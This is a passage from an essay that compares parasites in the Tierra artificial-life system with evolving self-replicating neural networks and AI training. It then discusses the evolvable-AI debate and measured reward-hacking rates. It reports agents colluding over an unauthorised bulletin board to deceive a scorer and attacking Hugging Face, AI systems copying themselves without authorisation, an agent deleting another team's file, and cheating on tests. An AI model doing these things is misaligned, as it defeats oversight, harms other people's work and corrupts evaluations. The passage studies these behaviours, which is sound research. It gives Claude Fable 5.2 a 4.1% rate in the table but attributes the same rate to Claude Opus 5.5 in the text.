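### Whether Ray built the parasites in

Ray wrote that parasitism and the other interactions "emerged spontaneously" from an ancestor that contained only the code for copying itself. Later authors have repeated the point. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026), a paper on servers that pay for their own copies in Bitcoin, says that Tierra's parasites arose "without external guidance".

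Although nobody wrote 0045aaa, 44 of its 45 instructions came unchanged from Ray's ancestor program, and it owed its success to four of his choices. He let creatures run any code in the soup, let template searches reach far beyond a creature's own code, set the slicer to favour short creatures in many runs, and wrote an ancestor that a single bit flip could turn into a parasite.

Only the first of these was necessary. If creatures could have run only their own code, the mutant's call would have failed and the mutant would have died without offspring.

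Parasites benefited from the long search distance but could probably have managed with less. In a full soup, about 375 adults share 60,000 instructions, one for every 160, so a search of 200 to 400 instructions in each direction covers two to five adults on average. The ancestor did not need that reach, because all its searches end within its 80 instructions. With a limit of 80 in each direction, a parasite would have had about one adult within reach. Parasites would have spread more slowly, but those next to a host could still have reproduced.

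The slicer setting mattered because parasites gained much less from being short when processor time was proportional to length.

The ancestor's layout mainly affected how soon parasites appeared. Copying errors flip a given bit in one of every 5,000 to 12,500 births. If parasitism had required two particular bits to flip in the same birth, that would have happened in one of every 25 to 156 million births. At 813 instructions per birth, the wait would be 20 to 127 billion instructions, whereas Ray's whole sequence from parasites to cheaters took about one billion. The wait would be much shorter if the first flip did no harm and could spread before the second occurred, or if other mutations led to the same result.

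Parasites could also exploit hosts that had changed from the ancestor Ray wrote. They kept returning as the hosts evolved in the billion-instruction run described earlier, though some may have survived unrecorded in small numbers between these episodes.

Such a short route would have been unlikely in a language where mutations break programs more often. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built organisms that are small neural networks. Each network memorises a program in ordinary Python and writes it out, and running that program trains the next network. Mistakes in the written program are the mutations. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies, and none of the other 17 could reproduce. One mistake, for example, changed the name the program gave the new network when saving it, so the system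 could not find it.

The one-bit route to the parasite is easy to see in hindsight. Lehman and colleagues warn about this hindsight bias, which makes events seem more predictable than they were. Nothing suggests that Ray arranged the ancestor's templates with parasites in mind. The first premise therefore holds in the limited sense that Ray made parasitism possible and easy to reach but did not specify it.

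### When replicators produce parasites

If the second premise is right, parasites should also appear in other systems where replicators can use copying machinery that they do not have to maintain. The biologist Eugene Koonin and two colleagues modeled a version of this idea mathematically in 2017. In their simplest model, a host's genome codes for an enzyme that copies genomes. A small mutation produces a genome that no longer codes for the enzyme but can still be copied by it, much as 0045aaa lost its copy procedure but could still call another program's. The researchers argued that populations without parasites are evolutionarily unstable.

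In that model, inefficient parasites die out, while efficient ones drive their hosts extinct and then die out too. In Tierra, however, hosts and parasites often persisted in cycles. One likely reason is that the model assumes a well-mixed population, whereas a parasite in Tierra can use only nearby hosts.

RNA can also lose the instructions for its copying machinery when that machinery is supplied from outside. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman's group put the RNA of a virus called Qβ into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it. They repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube and allowed less time for copying as the experiment went on. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. The viral RNA normally codes for part of the enzyme, but because the researchers supplied the enzyme, RNA without those instructions could still be copied. Shorter molecules were copied faster and took over. They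 are only a partial parallel to Tierra's parasites because they had no hosts to exhaust.

Avida, a later system of self-copying programs, gives each program its own memory, so a program cannot simply run its neighbour's code. To study parasites in Avida in 2014, Luis Zaman and colleagues had to enable them. A parasite could infect a host that performed at least one of the same logical tasks as the parasite, and then took processor time from it. Hosts that evolved alongside parasites developed more complex traits than hosts that evolved without them. Without access to other programs, selection for copying was not enough to produce Tierra's kind of parasite in Avida.

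Hintze's organisms were separated even more strictly. They could not read one another's files, so none could use a neighbour's network to reproduce, and selection improved their own copying instead. Hintze started a population of 100 with a deliberately poor copier and gave each organism 40 trillion arithmetic operations to spend. Training the organism's own network used up part of this budget, and each offspring cost another trillion. If C is the cost of training, in trillions of operations, the number of offspring is:

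k = 40 − C, rounded down (or zero if C exceeds 40)

The first organism's training took 15.6 trillion operations, which left enough operations for 24 offspring, but only about 5.5% of them were exact copies. After 16 generations, the average was 92%. The improvement came from two mutations that spread through the whole population, one that widened the network and another that raised its learning rate.

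Hintze selected a separate lineage for copying accurately with little computation, and the computation needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The lineage lost its attention layer, the part of the network that relates different positions in a text, because it could copy its genome without it. The parasites had also dropped code they didn't need, but only because their neighbours kept theirs.

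Replicators that can affect one another do not always turn to harmful exploitation. In 2024, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that self-copying programs can arise from random code, with no hand-written ancestor. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), which builds on that work, self-replicating programs settled on non-destructive strategies, even when they had to solve tasks together to get energy. Tierra's first parasites did not damage their hosts' code either, and its social creatures reproduced only with one another's help.

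These comparisons support a narrower version of the second premise. Parasites are likely when a replicator can use another's copying machinery and leaves more offspring by not carrying its own. How much harm they do, and whether cooperation evolves as well, depends on the system.

### Training one model on a chosen reward

Most AI training lacks the conditions that produced Tierra's parasites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model does not reproduce, and it usually has no neighbours whose code it could run. It resembles Tierra mainly because neither process requires results to come about the way the designer imagined. GenProg is a closer precedent because its developers, like those who train AI models, chose a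 score to stand for what they wanted.

One of Hintze's earlier experiments shows how much the score matters. He chose parents by how few resources they used to train their networks, treating lower use as faster replication, instead of giving organisms a fixed budget. In generation 17, a mutant whose damaged genes barely trained its network was chosen as the parent in 99 of the 100 draws. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

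A creature in Tierra could not have won this way, because a fast but sterile creature leaves no descendants. Hintze's mutant won because he selected on a substitute for reproductive success, and AI developers run a similar risk whenever they train a model on a substitute for what they want. Tierra had no such substitute, so it cannot show how this kind of failure arises.

The comparison with Tierra can also understate the problem in AI. The parasite 0045aaa had one way of using its neighbours, and Ray could trace it instruction by instruction. A language model, however, can carry a habit into new situations. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Anthropic researchers found in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misbehaviour.

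### Populations of AI agents

AI agents resemble Tierra's programs more closely when they compete and the successful ones supply the next generation. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds of arithmetic problems. The agents all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task.

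In one market, agents earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token, or fragment of text, they wrote. They started with 1,000 units. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the system replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was rewritten from the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. At the initial average of 309 tokens, an agent lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. By the last round, average token use had fallen to 160 and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%.

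The agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have planned this. Short answers survived, and the model was worse at arithmetic when it wrote less. In other populations, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round, and accuracy moved from 38% to 67%, a change that was not statistically significant. Rewriting the prompts therefore does not explain the collapse. In a market that fined wrong answers 500 units and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy reached 94%.

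Pilgrim and colleagues distinguish their result from reward hacking because they specified no reward function and no individual agent exploited a specification. That describes the agents fairly, but the researchers did set the prices and use profit to choose the parents, which is closer to a fitness function than anything in Tierra's early runs. The agents had no access to one another's work, so they could not become parasites. The experiment shows that selection can ruin a trait nobody has priced, which is a different danger from agents living off one another.

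Agents can also use one another's work without reproducing. Faisal describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which OpenAI meant to keep roughly 1,200 agents apart, but they set up a bulletin board without permission and posted over 70,000 messages there. They were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bulletin board resembles Tierra's open memory, but the agents were trying to do well on a test that people had written.

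Evolutionary search over code keeps and varies successful programs, as Tierra did, and some recent systems use a language model to write the variations. Hintze points out that the language model in such a system supplies mutations but does not itself reproduce. The programs do not copy themselves either, and a score chosen by the developers usually decides which ones survive.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

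The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have used Tierra to argue that AI may begin to evolve. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, their 2026 paper describes how parasites emerged in Tierra, then resistant hosts, then hyper-parasites. They consider selfish behaviour the default when an ecosystem combines reproduction, heredity, variation and selection.

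Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Tierra was an ecosystem scenario and most AI training is a breeder scenario, so Tierra's parasites are better evidence about a possible future form of AI than about most current systems.

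The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks Müller and his co-authors exaggerate how near that future is. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he agrees that the debate about AI risk needs more evolutionary thinking. He disagrees mainly about whether AI is escaping human selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise assumes that people will at first decide which systems get computing resources, and therefore which lineages grow.

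Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders have to judge a complex system by its behaviour and their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. They concede that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but argue that it could lead to an ecosystem scenario.

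Hintze's work suggests why self-copying alone does not get that far. A model that copies its own file makes an exact copy, so selection has no variation to act on. Training a new model introduces variation but takes much more computing. When Hintze had one of the smallest pre-trained language models teach its offspring, the process took billions of tokens and days of computing. The offspring inherited the genome almost exactly but only part of its parent's knowledge.

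AI lineages might not have to rely on random errors, however. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research pointed out when it announced the evolvable-AI paper that such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve themselves by design. That could make their evolution much faster than Tierra's and would make Tierra a poorer guide to its course. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but want measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

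### Anecdotes and rates

Even a close resemblance between Tierra's parasites and the behavior of AI systems would not tell us how often AI systems exploit loopholes. Lehman and colleagues describe their anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection, so runs in which nothing surprising happened had little chance of being included. Many surprising runs are missing too, because researchers often fix the bug and carry on without publishing anything. Nobody knows the total number of runs, so we cannot calculate a rate from the collection.

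The collection by Lehman and colleagues shows that surprises occur in many kinds of evolving system. They suggest that surprises may be "a universal property of all complex evolving systems", but selected examples cannot establish that. Tierra is also a selected example. People remember it because parasites appeared, and an artificial world in which nothing interesting evolved would have been less likely to become famous.

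Collecting more stories does not solve this. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents, of which 217, or 6%, involve reward hacking. That 6% is a share of complaints, so estimating how often agents cheat would also require knowing how many tasks they completed without incident.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat, so runs without cheating are counted too. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was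 still using.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Tierra could not have produced figures like these, because its creatures had no task on which to cheat. Counting the runs that produced parasites would only measure how readily parasitism evolves under Ray's settings. Gray Swan can compare what an agent did with what someone asked it to do, and can test different models on the same scenarios. All the models in the table were heavily optimized, yet their rates differ by a factor of nearly 80. Google DeepMind alone has models at 8.0% and 62.8%. A general tendency of optimization to find loopholes cannot explain differences that large, so much must depend on how developers train each model.

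The rates still apply only to Gray Swan's scenarios, and they are imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was 4.1%, so small differences between models may mean little. Detecting cheating is also difficult. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to check for cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.
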